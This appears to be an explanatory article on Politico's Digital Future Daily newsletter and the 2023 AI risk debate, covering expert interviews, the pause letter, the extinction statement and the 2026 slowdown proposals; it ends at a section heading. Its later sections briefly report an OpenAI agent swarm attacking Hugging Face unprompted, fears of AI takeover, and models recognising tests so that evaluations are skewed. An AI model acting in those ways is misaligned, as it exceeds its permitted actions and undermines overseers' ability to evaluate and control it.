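# Politico's Digital Future Daily and the AI debate of 2023

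## What Digital Future Daily was and what record of it is available

Digital Future Daily (DFD) is an email newsletter about new technology and its political effects. Politico, an American news organisation that covers politics and policy, started it in the spring of 2022. DFD published reporting and an interview series, The Future in 5 Questions. In 2023, its first full calendar year, artificial intelligence became a major political subject in Washington. An open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, senators questioned the head of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and President Biden signed an executive order on AI.

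This account of Digital Future Daily (DFD) draws on the trade press, on memos from Politico's editors to their staff that a trade site reprinted, and on outside organisations that dealt with the newsletter's writers and guests. It uses none of the newsletter's own pages. These sources are enough to date the newsletter's start and name some of the people behind it, but they leave large gaps, and some common claims about DFD can't be checked against them.

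### Politico's newsletters and their readers

Politico began publishing in January 2007, on the web and in a print edition that lasted until 18 December 2025. When the print edition ended, The Daily Cartoonist carried remarks by Politico's cartoonist, Matt Wuerker, who described the intended readers as "the Inside the Beltway crowd", a reference to the motorway around Washington. The New Yorker described Politico as highly influential though hardly a mass-market publication, and gave as its example the draft Supreme Court opinion overturning Roe v. Wade, which Politico obtained and published in 2022. The German publisher Axel Springer had by then bought the company for more than a billion dollars. Politico had a global staff of about 750 in January 2026, according to Tani (2026), in *Politico announces layoffs, new product*.

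Newsletters have been central to the business for most of that time. The best known is Playbook, a morning email that co-founder Mike Allen wrote for years. Owens recalls in *How Politico kicked off the editorial newsletter renaissance* that the New York Times once profiled Allen under the headline "The Man the White House Wakes Up To". Allen left in 2016 and later helped found the competitor Axios, but Playbook kept growing. Poynter (2017) reported that it had added 130,000 subscribers in the eight months after its new writers took over. That was a rise of about 25 percent, which implies a list of roughly 650,000.

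Poynter also described how Politico tested a second, afternoon edition of Playbook. It sent a prototype to about 200 devoted readers, and more than 70 percent opened it. Politico then widened the group and launched the edition once the open rate had held above 60 percent. The Recast began as an editorial idea in 2020, when staff at a regular meeting called "What are we missing?" proposed a newsletter on race and identity, then asked whether it would offer something new to both Politico and the market. It launched in February 2021 with an interview every Friday, so DFD was not the first Politico newsletter with a regular interview. Nieman Lab's *With The Recast, Politico looks to redefine who counts as a ‘politico’* (2021) gives a total of 35 Politico newsletters, excluding those sent only to paying members.

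Those paying members subscribe to Politico Pro, a service for people who follow policy as part of their jobs. Politico has changed what is free and what is paid over the years, sometimes within a single newsletter. MediaPost's *'Politico' Takes Daily Newsletters Weekly For Some Readers* reported that non-members would get several policy newsletters weekly instead of daily, and that Morning Technology was due to follow. Government offices also subscribe, and TheWrap's *Ryan Lizza Exits Politico, Says Outlet Would ‘Grovel’ for Trump* recounts how federal spending on Politico subscriptions became a political issue in 2025. The company still mixes free and paid access. Roush (2026), in *Politico is launching a tech legal newsletter*, describes a technology law newsletter that will be free during a preview period and then open to Pro members and to individuals who subscribe to it directly.

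A Washington policy newsletter can matter with a modest readership if the right few thousand people open it. This is one reason to care whom DFD interviewed. But because its readership was so specialized, DFD is a poor guide to what the wider public was reading about AI.

### How it began, and who made it

The clearest evidence of DFD's origin is a memo from Sudeep Reddy, then a senior Politico editor, announcing that Steve Heuser would become the organisation's first global technology editor. Talking Biz News reprints it in full in *Politico names Heuser its global tech editor*. Reddy called Heuser the "architect" of DFD, "a lively new newsletter about the next wave of technology" that had appeared "this spring". The reprint is undated, but Chris Roush (2026), who runs Talking Biz News, says in *Politico global tech editor Heuser among the departures* that Heuser took the technology job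 in 2022, which dates DFD's launch to spring of that year.

Before DFD, Heuser edited the Boston Globe's Ideas section and its science coverage, and spent two years as the paper's biotech reporter. Politico then brought him to Washington to launch The Agenda, a policy publication, where he oversaw long packages on 5G networks, the digital divide, cyberwar and the internet of things. After that he edited Politico Magazine. In the memo, Reddy presented DFD as a preview of Heuser's new role, which was to find new ways of covering "the battle for power across the global technology landscape". Reddy also promised that Politico would keep building the newsletter "in the coming years".

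The memo never mentions artificial intelligence, though "the next wave of technology" could easily include it, and a staff announcement is not a reliable guide to what a newsletter prints. The omission fits the date, the spring of 2022, when ChatGPT did not yet exist and DFD's founders described a newsletter about emerging technology in general.

A second memo, from Heuser, probably dates from the first days of January 2023, since it refers to that week's CES, the annual technology trade show in Las Vegas, and to Politico's plans for the year. In the version Talking Biz News reprinted, Heuser promised special editions of DFD from the show floor and named global technology as one of Politico's "targeted growth areas for 2023". He singled out stories about Twitter, Elon Musk, semiconductor subsidies and the fate of technology bills in Congress. This memo does not mention AI either, though ChatGPT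 had been public for about five weeks.

Outside sources firmly identify Derek Robertson as one of the newsletter's writers. He was due to appear at South by Southwest, the festival of technology and culture in Austin, Texas, on 10 March 2024. His speaker page, SXSW's *Derek Robertson*, describes him as a reporter for DFD who covers "the intersection of emerging technology, politics, and Silicon Valley culture". Participants supply these descriptions, so this is probably Robertson's own account of his beat, which was broader than AI even after the events of 2023.

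Talking Biz News reported that Politico had hired Mohar Chatterjee to cover technology and artificial intelligence. Chatterjee had been a fellow at Politico for the previous year and had master's degrees in journalism and computer science. The notice does not connect the job to DFD, so it is evidence about the newsroom's priorities but not about the newsletter's contents.

DFD is easy to confuse with Morning Tech, Politico's older technology newsletter, which went out at six every weekday morning. When UNC introduced a podcast interview with Alexandra Levine, then the author of Morning Tech, it assumed that anyone working in tech policy had probably read the newsletter. Morning Tech had its own writers. Brendan Bordelon wrote it through 2022, and *Culhane becomes Politico’s Morning Tech writer* (Roush, 2023) names Mallory Culhane as the successor in February 2023. A 2023 quotation from "Politico's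 tech newsletter" could come from either one unless the newsletter's title is given.

### What became of it

Robertson's festival listing, from March 2024, is the latest dated evidence of DFD in these outside sources. The record of the team around it continues into 2026. Heuser was still running technology coverage in November 2025, when Roush (2025) reported in *Politico hires deputy tech editor, names deputy health care editor* that Politico had hired John Hewitt Jones as a deputy. In January 2026 Politico told staff it would cut about 3 percent of them, or about 22 people. By early March Heuser had left in a restructuring.

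Politico then reorganised its technology coverage as "Decoded by Politico", which it announced on 16 September 2026 (Roush, 2026, *Politico launches Decoded, a tech policy coverage initiative*). Decoded draws on nearly 50 journalists and was to include a daily newsletter from 5 October, written by Bordelon, Calder McHugh, Christine Mui and Sam Sutton and edited by Emma Anderson and Hewitt Jones. Politico described the subject as the intersection of technology, policy and power, which is very close to what DFD originally covered.

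Roush does not mention DFD in reporting Decoded's launch, and the newsletters' similar subject matter does not prove that Decoded is DFD's successor. Politico does sometimes announce the end of a newsletter. *Politico ends weekly labor newsletter* (Roush, 2026) quotes the farewell that Weekly Shift's reporter wrote to readers in May 2026. The trade coverage used here contains no comparable notice for DFD, and the date of its last edition, if it has had one, remains unknown.

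### ChatGPT, GPT-4 and two kinds of worry

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that replies to typed questions and instructions in fluent prose. It runs on a large language model, a system that learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next and that developers then train further to give useful answers. Researchers had worked with such models for years, but ChatGPT made one available to anybody with a web browser, including legislators and their staff. On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a considerably more capable model, and within days the pause letter called for a halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4.

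The arguments that followed centered on two kinds of worry. Present harms are damage that AI already does. For example, a company's screening software may mark down job applicants from one ethnic group, or police may arrest the wrong man because a face-recognition system picked him out. Extreme risks are possible future catastrophes, including the loss of human control over AI systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned the UN Security Council in September 2026 that "we could lose control of the future to AI" (Hendrix, 2026, *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI*).

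An investigator can examine a present harm such as biased hiring case by case, because there is an applicant, a decision and usually a record of it. There is no past case of humanity losing control to AI, so anyone who argues for that risk has to reason from trends in what the systems can do, from experiments, and from general considerations about what very capable systems might pursue. The remedies also tend to differ. Someone worried mainly about biased hiring will ask for audits and enforcement of discrimination law, while someone worried about loss of control may want tests before release or limits on training itself.

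Much of the disagreement in 2023 was about which AI risks lawmakers should prioritize. One side feared that talk of extinction would draw lawmakers' attention away from people whom AI was already hurting. The other replied that a catastrophe has to be prevented because nobody can correct it afterwards. Some people held both concerns, but Congress had limited time and had to choose what each hearing would cover.

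The labels can also overlap, because "present" refers to time and "extreme" to severity, so a harm can be both. *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?* (Hendrix, 2026) collected headlines from a single week of September 2026 that included Iran's use of an Anthropic model to target US Navy warships, a possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons, which Anthropic blocked, and a cyberattack by a swarm of OpenAI agents. In 2023 most speakers would have classed such events as future dangers. The two terms work best as descriptions of what a given speaker was stressing at the time, rather than as permanent categories for every danger.

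### What the surviving evidence can support

If a credible organisation recorded it at the time, outside sources can show that DFD interviewed or quoted a particular person, and sometimes what that person said. The public events of 2023 are easier to verify because the letters, testimony and orders exist independently of anyone's coverage.

Reposts on other organisations' websites are a poor guide to how often DFD wrote about AI, because they are a skewed sample. A university or think tank has a reason to repost an interview with one of its own researchers, but not the next day's edition about cryptocurrency or satellites. A weekday newsletter produces about 250 editions a year, so ten surviving items about AI could reflect near-daily coverage or only ten editions on the subject. Because each repost was chosen by the organisation it features, the collection is also weak evidence of whether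 DFD was generally alarmed or sceptical, or whether it relied on company executives more than on academics and campaigners.

The idea that DFD made an "AI pivot" in 2023 is plausible. The newsletter began with a broad brief, two staff memos from its first year do not mention AI, and the news of 2023 would have pulled almost any technology publication toward the subject. But a pivot is a change in the proportion of coverage, so establishing one would require listing every edition from the spring of 2022 to the end of 2023, setting a rule for what makes an edition "about AI" (its lead item, for instance), and comparing the share before ChatGPT with the share after GPT-4.

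A sample of editions would be enough for the count. Suppose AI led 20 percent of editions in the earlier period and 50 percent in the later one. Random samples of 50 editions from each period would show a gap of around 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 18 points either way, which is enough to show that the share had changed. Reading those 100 emails would take a few days. The samples have to be random, and the reposted editions are not a random selection. A fair test would also apply the same rule to Morning Tech, since a rise in both newsletters would point to the news of the year more than to any decision particular to DFD.

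Even a full count would measure only what Politico sent. Pew Research Center reported in February 2026 that most Americans who get news from email newsletters do not read most of the ones they receive. Washington professionals may read more of theirs, but checking would require Politico's figures on who opened which edition.

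## What the interviews and quoted experts said

DFD asked every guest in its interview series, The Future in 5 Questions, to name an underrated big idea, an overhyped technology, the book that most shaped their conception of the future, something government could be doing about technology but isn't, and what had surprised them most that year.

The interview format seems to be older than ChatGPT. In September 2022, about ten weeks before ChatGPT's release, the Benton Institute's *5 questions for Meredith Broussard* (2022) pointed readers to a Politico interview with Broussard, who writes books on the limitations of technology. The entry does not name DFD, but its title fits the series.

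Guests all answered the same five questions, which makes it easier to compare their views on, for example, the year's biggest surprise. None of the questions mentions AI, so a guest who brought it up in 2023 did so by choice. It is harder to tell why a guest left a subject out. Someone who never mentioned extinction in five short answers may have thought the risk absurd, or may have preferred to discuss another subject, such as chips.

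The wording also influences the answers a little. The question about government implies that government has left something useful undone, so a guest who thought Washington was already doing too much would have to dispute that premise before answering. "Underrated" and "overhyped" depend on what the guest thinks other people believe, so two guests could agree about a technology's merits and still disagree about whether it was overhyped.

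The lack of follow-up questions is a bigger loss, because a guest can make a bold prediction, give one example and move on to talking about books. This happened in the one interview that an outside institution has posted in full with credit to Politico.

### Neil Thompson on the price of progress

Neil Thompson directs the FutureTech project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which studies where computing is heading and what that means for the economy. Chatterjee (2023) interviewed him for DFD in *5 Questions for Neil Thompson*, which MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy posted on Sunday 4 June. The introduction refers to "this Friday", so the DFD edition probably went out on 2 June, three days after the extinction statement. Thompson talked about cost and did not bring up extinction or biased algorithms.

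Thompson's underrated idea was that progress in computing is slowing down, which he admitted sounds odd given the news of astonishing AI results. For decades, performance gains came from better hardware. Under Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles every couple of years, a customer could wait and then buy a much better machine for about the same money. With deep learning, by contrast, he said "you spend a ton more to do a ton more". That technique, which is behind nearly all current AI, trains networks of simple computing units on large amounts of data.

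As a hypothetical example, suppose each clear improvement in a model takes ten times as much computing as the last, and a developer wants one every two years. If hardware doubles in power over those two years at the same price, each improvement costs five times as much as the last. After a $100 million run, the next three would cost $500 million, $2.5 billion and $12.5 billion. If hardware stopped improving, they would cost $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion.

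Thompson's real example was GPT-4, which he said had cost more than $100 million to train, a figure he attributed to OpenAI. He said "people there", presumably at OpenAI, thought there would probably not be another step in the same pattern because costs were rising so fast. He concluded that there is an "intrinsic cap" on what deep learning can achieve through spending alone, because at some point the next system will cost more than anyone wants to pay. He expected this to happen over the following five to ten years.

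These answers needed a follow-up. "More than $100 million" is a minimum, and Thompson did not say whether it covered only the final training run or also staff, experiments and failed attempts. He did not name the people who doubted that another step would come, or say what would count as a step "in the same pattern", though the prediction depends heavily on that phrase. Chatterjee noted that the responses had been edited for length and clarity, so some of this may have come up and been cut.

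Thompson answered the book question with a graph he had seen in a seminar by Horst Simon, a former head of computing at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The graph illustrates the hardware half of Thompson's argument. Shrinking transistors, the tiny switches that make up chips, used to let engineers fit more of them on a chip. Each transistor also used proportionally less power, so engineers could run the chip faster without overheating it. Transistors kept shrinking, but the power savings stopped and chip speeds levelled off. Thompson said that computers in 2023 ran at about the same speed as they had 15 years earlier.

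After that, most of the gains went to programs that can split their work into pieces and run them at once. Programs that must run one step at a time gained much less, and Thompson said most of what people do with computers is of that kind. This complicates his case about AI, because training a neural network splits up very well. The slowdown on Simon's graph therefore hurts ordinary software more than it hurts deep learning. It worsens AI's costs only to the extent that computing as a whole stops getting cheaper.

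Thompson wanted the United States government to invest "ten, a hundred times more" in working out what the next era of computing will look like. He called the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American semiconductor manufacturing, a good first step, but he wanted much more work on what could replace CMOS, the standard technology for making chips. He thought the country was losing its lead. He asked whether future computers could be 1,000 times more power-efficient or 100 times faster. If a chip 100 times faster cost no more than today's, a $10 billion training run would cost $100 million, which would lift the cap he had described at the start.

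Thompson justified using public money by saying that advances in computing spill over into the rest of society. This is a standard economic argument for subsidy, since a company that pays for basic research captures only part of the benefit. But he gave no baseline for the multiplier, so the amount of funding he wants is unclear. He also runs a research group on the future of computing, which doesn't make him wrong but is relevant to his recommendation of a hundredfold increase in the field's funding.

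He also thought blockchain was overhyped, because an ordinary database offers most of its supposed benefits. Its distributed design can even be a drawback, for example when goods never arrive and someone needs to reverse the payment. He was surprised that year by how effective large language models had become. One of his students would paste a paragraph into ChatGPT, ask how an economics reviewer would criticise it, and usually get one or two useful ideas.

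### Did another step follow?

Models available in 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4, and training costs have risen past $100 million. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said in 2024 that models then in training cost closer to $1 billion. Like the GPT-4 figure, that is an executive's round number. Developers seldom publish what a training run costs, so it is hard to compare costs consistently up to 2026. Still, a tenfold rise in about a year and a half is roughly the escalation Thompson described, and it did not deter the companies.

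The narrower prediction, about a step "in the same pattern", was somewhat more accurate. OpenAI took another such step in February 2025 when it released GPT-4.5, which it called its largest model so far and which relied mainly on more of the same kind of training. The high price of using it was a real problem, and less than five months later OpenAI withdrew it from its service for software developers in favour of a cheaper model that did about as well on many tasks.

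By then much of the progress was coming from better methods. Developers trained models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers and let them work longer before replying. They also kept finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. Thompson's answer largely left out these improvements because he was comparing better hardware with bigger budgets.

In April 2023, a Politico newsletter cited "The Main Resource is the Human", a paper by Micah Musser and colleagues from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The paper examines the roles of talent and computing power in AI progress. CSET's *Have Compute, Will Travel* (2023) describes the newsletter as covering the fast-changing field of AI and the debate over regulating it, but does not specify which Politico newsletter it was. If skilled researchers are scarcer than computing power,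 rising computing costs limit AI progress less than they appear to.

Thompson was right that deep learning improves with more spending, and the newer methods also use a great deal of computing. His forecast that costs would soon halt progress has failed so far, but his window of five to ten years runs to 2033, and costs may still become too high for anyone to pay.

### Old problems and overrated apocalypses

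Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in responsible AI, answered Politico's questions in July 2023. The Berkman Klein Center, the Harvard institute where Chowdhury was a fellow, published an extract that appears to answer the question about what had been surprising that year. Unlike Thompson, who had been surprised by what the models could do, Chowdhury was surprised and frustrated by "how ahistorical tech can be". Chowdhury said people were treating conversations from years before as new, although "very few of these problems are new problems".

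The two answers are compatible, since a new technology can cause a familiar problem. If Chowdhury is right, lawmakers in 2023 had more to draw on than they thought, at least on present harms. The extract does not list the problems Chowdhury had in mind. The argument is much weaker for loss of human control, because that worry concerns systems that did not exist during those earlier conversations. A familiar problem can also become harder to handle when the tool that causes it is suddenly cheap and available to everyone.

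Ethan Mollick, who teaches at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, was more direct about extreme risks. Penn Today's *Five questions for Ethan Mollick* summarised a Politico interview in one sentence, saying he discussed how unpredictable AI development is, why the technology's "apocalyptic" capabilities are overrated, and why government needs to set clear regulatory guidelines. The notice does not name DFD and has no date, so the interview may not be from 2023.

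Mollick has made a similar argument elsewhere. Analytics at Wharton's *We're Focusing on the Wrong Kind of AI Apocalypse* summarises an essay for Time in which he put the immediate threats of misinformation and deepfakes (convincing fake images, audio or video) ahead of apocalyptic ones. In July 2025 he was a guest on a programme from the Boston radio station WBUR (2025), whose host paraphrased his advice as "Just calm down". On this view, people can still choose how to bring AI into their lives, and they have a better chance of avoiding the frightening outcomes if more of them do so soon.

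There is some tension in the Penn Today summary, because if nobody can predict where AI is going, it is hard to be confident that its most dangerous capabilities are overrated. Mollick may have meant that these capabilities get too much attention compared with nearer problems. That reading fits the Time essay better, and it can be true even if the danger is real.

Mollick said government should set clear rules, and Thompson said it should fund research. Rules can affect products already on sale, while research into new kinds of chip may take many years to produce results. In these texts, neither man proposed a halt to training.

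### Experts quoted in the news coverage

Politico's newsletters also quoted specialists in their ordinary reporting. Wendell Wallach, who works on the ethics of emerging technology, appeared in a DFD edition titled "AI companies try to self-regulate". The Carnegie Council's notice *Politico* (2023) advertised the edition on 2 August, a week after Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Self-regulation had advantages, since the companies knew their own systems better than any regulator did and could act before Congress passed anything, but a company can drop a voluntary promise when it becomes expensive. The notice gives Wallach's topic but doesn't quote him, so his position is not clear from it.

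Politico interviewed Heather Frase, a senior fellow at CSET, about a public test of large language models planned for DEF CON, a hacking convention, in August 2023. CSET's *An AI Reckoning Coming in August* quotes Frase as saying that the event would yield "a huge thing of value in a short amount of time" but was "not sufficient", because some flaws would take much longer to find. This is a sensible view, since hackers can prove a flaw exists by getting a model to do something dangerous, but failing to do so over a weekend doesn't rule one out.

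Other guests came from advocacy groups. Steven Renderos, executive director of the campaign group MediaJustice, answered the five questions for DFD, and MediaJustice's *Steven Renderos Featured in Politico's Digital Future Daily* lists three of them, worded almost as they were for Thompson. Matt Stoller, an antitrust campaigner and research director of the American Economic Liberties Project, closed the 2023 series on 15 December, according to the organisation's notice *Politico* (2023). Neither notice includes any answers.

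The guests named here are known only from their employers' notices, so they are not a fair sample of the people DFD interviewed. A start-up founder or a civil servant may have had no one to post such a notice. None of the named guests is a serving legislator or official, which is weak evidence that DFD didn't interview any. The employers also chose which words to quote. Harvard quoted one of Chowdhury's answers, out of a possible five, and the others may have been about a different subject.

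## The two public warnings and the replies to them

Two non-profit groups published warnings about AI in the spring of 2023 and collected signatures for them. The Future of Life Institute, which works on extreme risks from new technology, issued the pause letter in March. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research and advocacy group, published the extinction statement on 30 May.

### The pause letter

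In *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Labs could keep selling their existing models, and most AI research could continue. The institute wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to cover "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange it quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

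The letter did not name anyone to verify the pause. It called for outside experts to audit the safety protocols that they and the labs would develop during the pause. The protocols had to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard of proof in a criminal trial. That standard would have been very hard to meet for systems that, according to the letter, not even their creators could understand or predict.

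The phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" was also vague. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested using the total computation in a training run as a rough measure, so that a pause could cover every run above some threshold. The institute gave no figure for the threshold, and OpenAI had published too little about how it built GPT-4 for outsiders to calculate one confidently. The letter also listed other reforms, including a dedicated AI regulator, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for AI-made content and legal liability for harm. The institute conceded that these would take longer than six months but hoped a pause would build the political will for them.

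The letter is dated 22 March but became news a week later, when Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories. By 5 May the institute's total was 27,565, although Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, had claimed more than 30,000 on 31 March. The May figure is safer. The earlier one may have included unchecked names, since the letter leaked before its planned release and pranksters added people who had never signed.

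Genuine signatories included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Few came from the leading labs, though the institute's list of prominent names includes three research scientists from Google's DeepMind.

Politico interviewed the institute's policy director, Mark Brakel, about AI hype and race dynamics, among other subjects. Akhil mentioned the interview but did not say whether it ran in DFD or how Brakel answered.

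### Six months without a pause

Washington barely reacted to the letter. TechTarget's *Effort to pause AI development lands with thud in Washington* noted that Senator Gary Peters, who had led a hearing on AI that same month, had not commented on it. When a reporter raised the letter at the White House, press secretary Karine Jean-Pierre said a "comprehensive process" on AI was already under way. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, saw the letter as an alarm bell but disagreed with its assumption that AI needed a fundamentally new system of government, and wanted to upgrade existing efforts instead.

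The Center for AI and Digital Policy, whose president had signed the letter, asked an existing regulator, the Federal Trade Commission, to stop new GPT releases. This request was narrower than a worldwide halt to training, but the FTC had legal powers over the company releasing the models.

No general pause followed. Altman said at an MIT event in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. Outsiders had only his word for this, but if it was true, the company at the centre of the dispute was roughly doing what the letter asked without having agreed to it.

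Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't*, written about six months after the letter, concluded that its organisers had failed to get a pause but had helped to make fear of AI respectable. That is plausible, though it is hard to separate the letter's effect from that of ChatGPT, which people could try for themselves and find alarming. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, now talked about "slowing down" and put his hopes in a British summit on AI safety that November. He pointed to China's approval process for chatbots as proof that governments can slow AI if they want to. But China's process covered what companies released to the public, while the letter was about training, which a company can do in private.

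Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the AI company Inflection, thought the letter had damaged its authors' standing with the developers they needed to persuade. He accused them of "virtue signaling" and of acting as if only they cared about humanity.

### The extinction statement

In a single sentence of 22 words, the Center for AI Safety called it a "global priority" to reduce the danger that AI could wipe out humanity, and ranked that danger with pandemics and nuclear war. A preamble more than twice as long explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023).

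Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed by the day of release. This time the signatories included the heads of three leading labs: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bengio also signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, who had just left Google to speak more freely. No leader from Meta had signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, and so avoided the false names that had embarrassed the Future of Life Institute.

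Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that the statement was short so that experts who disagreed about particular dangers or remedies could all sign it. He said a menu of 30 possible interventions "dilutes the message". He also called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed their worries only in private.

The extinction statement was so short that people could sign it for very different reasons. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1 percent could sign alongside someone who put it at 50 percent, and neither had to say how much money or freedom they would give up to reduce it. The pause letter asked for an act that somebody could, at least in principle, check. By October 2023 people could ask whether the labs had stopped, whereas nothing a lab did that year would have clearly broken the extinction statement. Altman had complained that the pause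 letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Meyer (2023) observed in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* that the extinction statement had no more nuance but left out the call for a pause.

Governments readily welcomed the one-sentence statement. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said his government was "looking very carefully at this", which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* quoted approvingly. The newsletter also cited a new White House research plan that mentioned existential risk from AI, but that plan came out a week before the statement, so it was not a response to it.

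### Present harms and the charge of distraction

Emily Bender, a computational linguist, criticized the pause letter as "unhinged A.I. hype" that would help companies sell their products. Bender wanted policymakers to look at how people use the technology to concentrate power. The letter's first footnote cites Bender's work on the dangers of language models as evidence. Meyer (2023), in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*, listed a separate objection from the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. They said the letter focused on speculative threats and offered nothing against misinformation, the unpaid use of artists' and writers' work, or leaks of personal data.

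The Future of Life Institute replied that the two kinds of risk were "not mutually exclusive", and that it had supported the European Union's AI Act and action against misleading claims about AI. On hype, it admitted that it might be wrong about how soon AI would match people at almost any task, but thought the consequences of being right were too serious to ignore. The Center for AI Safety argued that different risks often have the same remedies. Its examples were making developers legally liable and giving people the power to override an AI system's decisions, both taken from the AI Now Institute, a group better known for its work on present harms.

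Kapoor and Narayanan were right about the letter's main demand. A halt to training would not have helped anyone already harmed by an existing model. They were less fair to its list of reforms, since watermarks and liability would apply to ordinary misinformation and damage. Liability works better for these harms than for extinction, because no court would be left to award damages, although fear of lawsuits might make developers more careful in general.

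None of this fully resolves the worry about attention, because lawmakers could still spend most of their time on one kind of risk even if the remedies overlap.

### Enforcement and rivals

Andrew Ng, an influential computer scientist, called the moratorium "a terrible idea" because only governments could enforce it, and they would be halting a technology they didn't understand. Tim Hwang, who ran the data company FiscalNote, thought the letter's concerns were valid but considered it impractical to tell an entire industry to stop making money. Others asked why China or Russia would stop. Arati Prabhakar, the White House science adviser, doubted there was "a single plug" to pull.

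The institute reasonably answered that few organisations would have to pause, since very few could train a model beyond GPT-4. It also believed the labs would privately welcome a pause that bound their competitors too. As a precedent, it cited the biologists who halted some experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) in the 1970s and met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to agree on safety rules. But those biologists were not in a commercial race worth tens of billions of dollars.

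The institute answered concerns about foreign rivals by saying that six months is too short for anyone to catch up. A rival that is a year behind would not catch up in that time, but it would halve the gap. The letter also asked for "at least" six months, and the reforms it wanted would take longer, so critics had some reason to doubt that the halt would end on schedule.

*Coordinated Pausing* describes a scheme that ties a pause to test results instead of a date. Developers would stop when a model showed dangerous capabilities and resume only after meeting safety thresholds. The paper sets out four versions:

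- Each developer pauses voluntarily, under public pressure.
- Developers agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions.
- One auditor tests several companies' models, and all of them pause if any model fails.
- The law requires both the tests and the pause.

This would remove the arbitrary six-month period and give someone the job of checking. The voluntary version would still have the problem Hwang raised, and the legal version would apply in only one country unless others passed similar laws.

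### What the companies stood to gain

Meyer suspected that the extinction statement attracted lab leaders because it made their technology sound powerful without limiting what they could do. Altman had also backed government licences for the most advanced models, including in his Senate testimony that May. Licences can protect the public, but they can also protect established companies from smaller competitors that are less able to afford the lawyers and testing.

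Hendrycks's answer about private worries has some support. Hinton had given up a job at Google, and most of the academics who signed weren't selling chatbots. Meta's absence also suggests that not every AI company saw the statement as good publicity. Still, signing required very little of the executives, so it is poor evidence of what they would sacrifice to reduce the risk, though decent evidence that they thought it worth acknowledging.

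### The return of the question in 2026

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, asked the US government for a way to slow AI down if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Company leaders followed on 12 September, when Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed it within nine hours. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, but Musk had in fact signed the pause letter.

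In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI was doing so much of the work of building the next AI that progress had sped up sharply since about the summer. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

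He also argued that a pause had "made little sense" in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a good objection to a pause for technical research, but a weaker one to the letter's other purpose of giving regulators and the public time to prepare. Amodei himself counted time for public deliberation among the benefits of slowing down in 2026.

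His plan has three steps. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian states. The evaluators would fill the pause letter's gap on verification. Anthropic committed to them at once, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). However, the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam warned that models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested, which would make the evaluators' findings less reliable.

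The old objections also returned. On China, Amodei accepted that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead. David Sacks, a technology investor and adviser to President Trump, told the labs to go ahead without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI at least made a visible sacrifice by putting off its own share sale beyond 2026, citing safety work.

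*Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (ABC News, 2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown. Trump called the alarm a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China. Voters seem to have disagreed. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cited a poll in which 60 percent wanted to slow AI for safety even if China got ahead.

On 29 September six companies, including Meta, signed a one-page accord at the White House that Trump called "morally binding". It calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, but Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized it as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) asked for legislation, including mandatory testing and speed limits on AI that improves itself. Amodei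 still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

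## What Congress and the White House did

### The hearing of 16 May 2023

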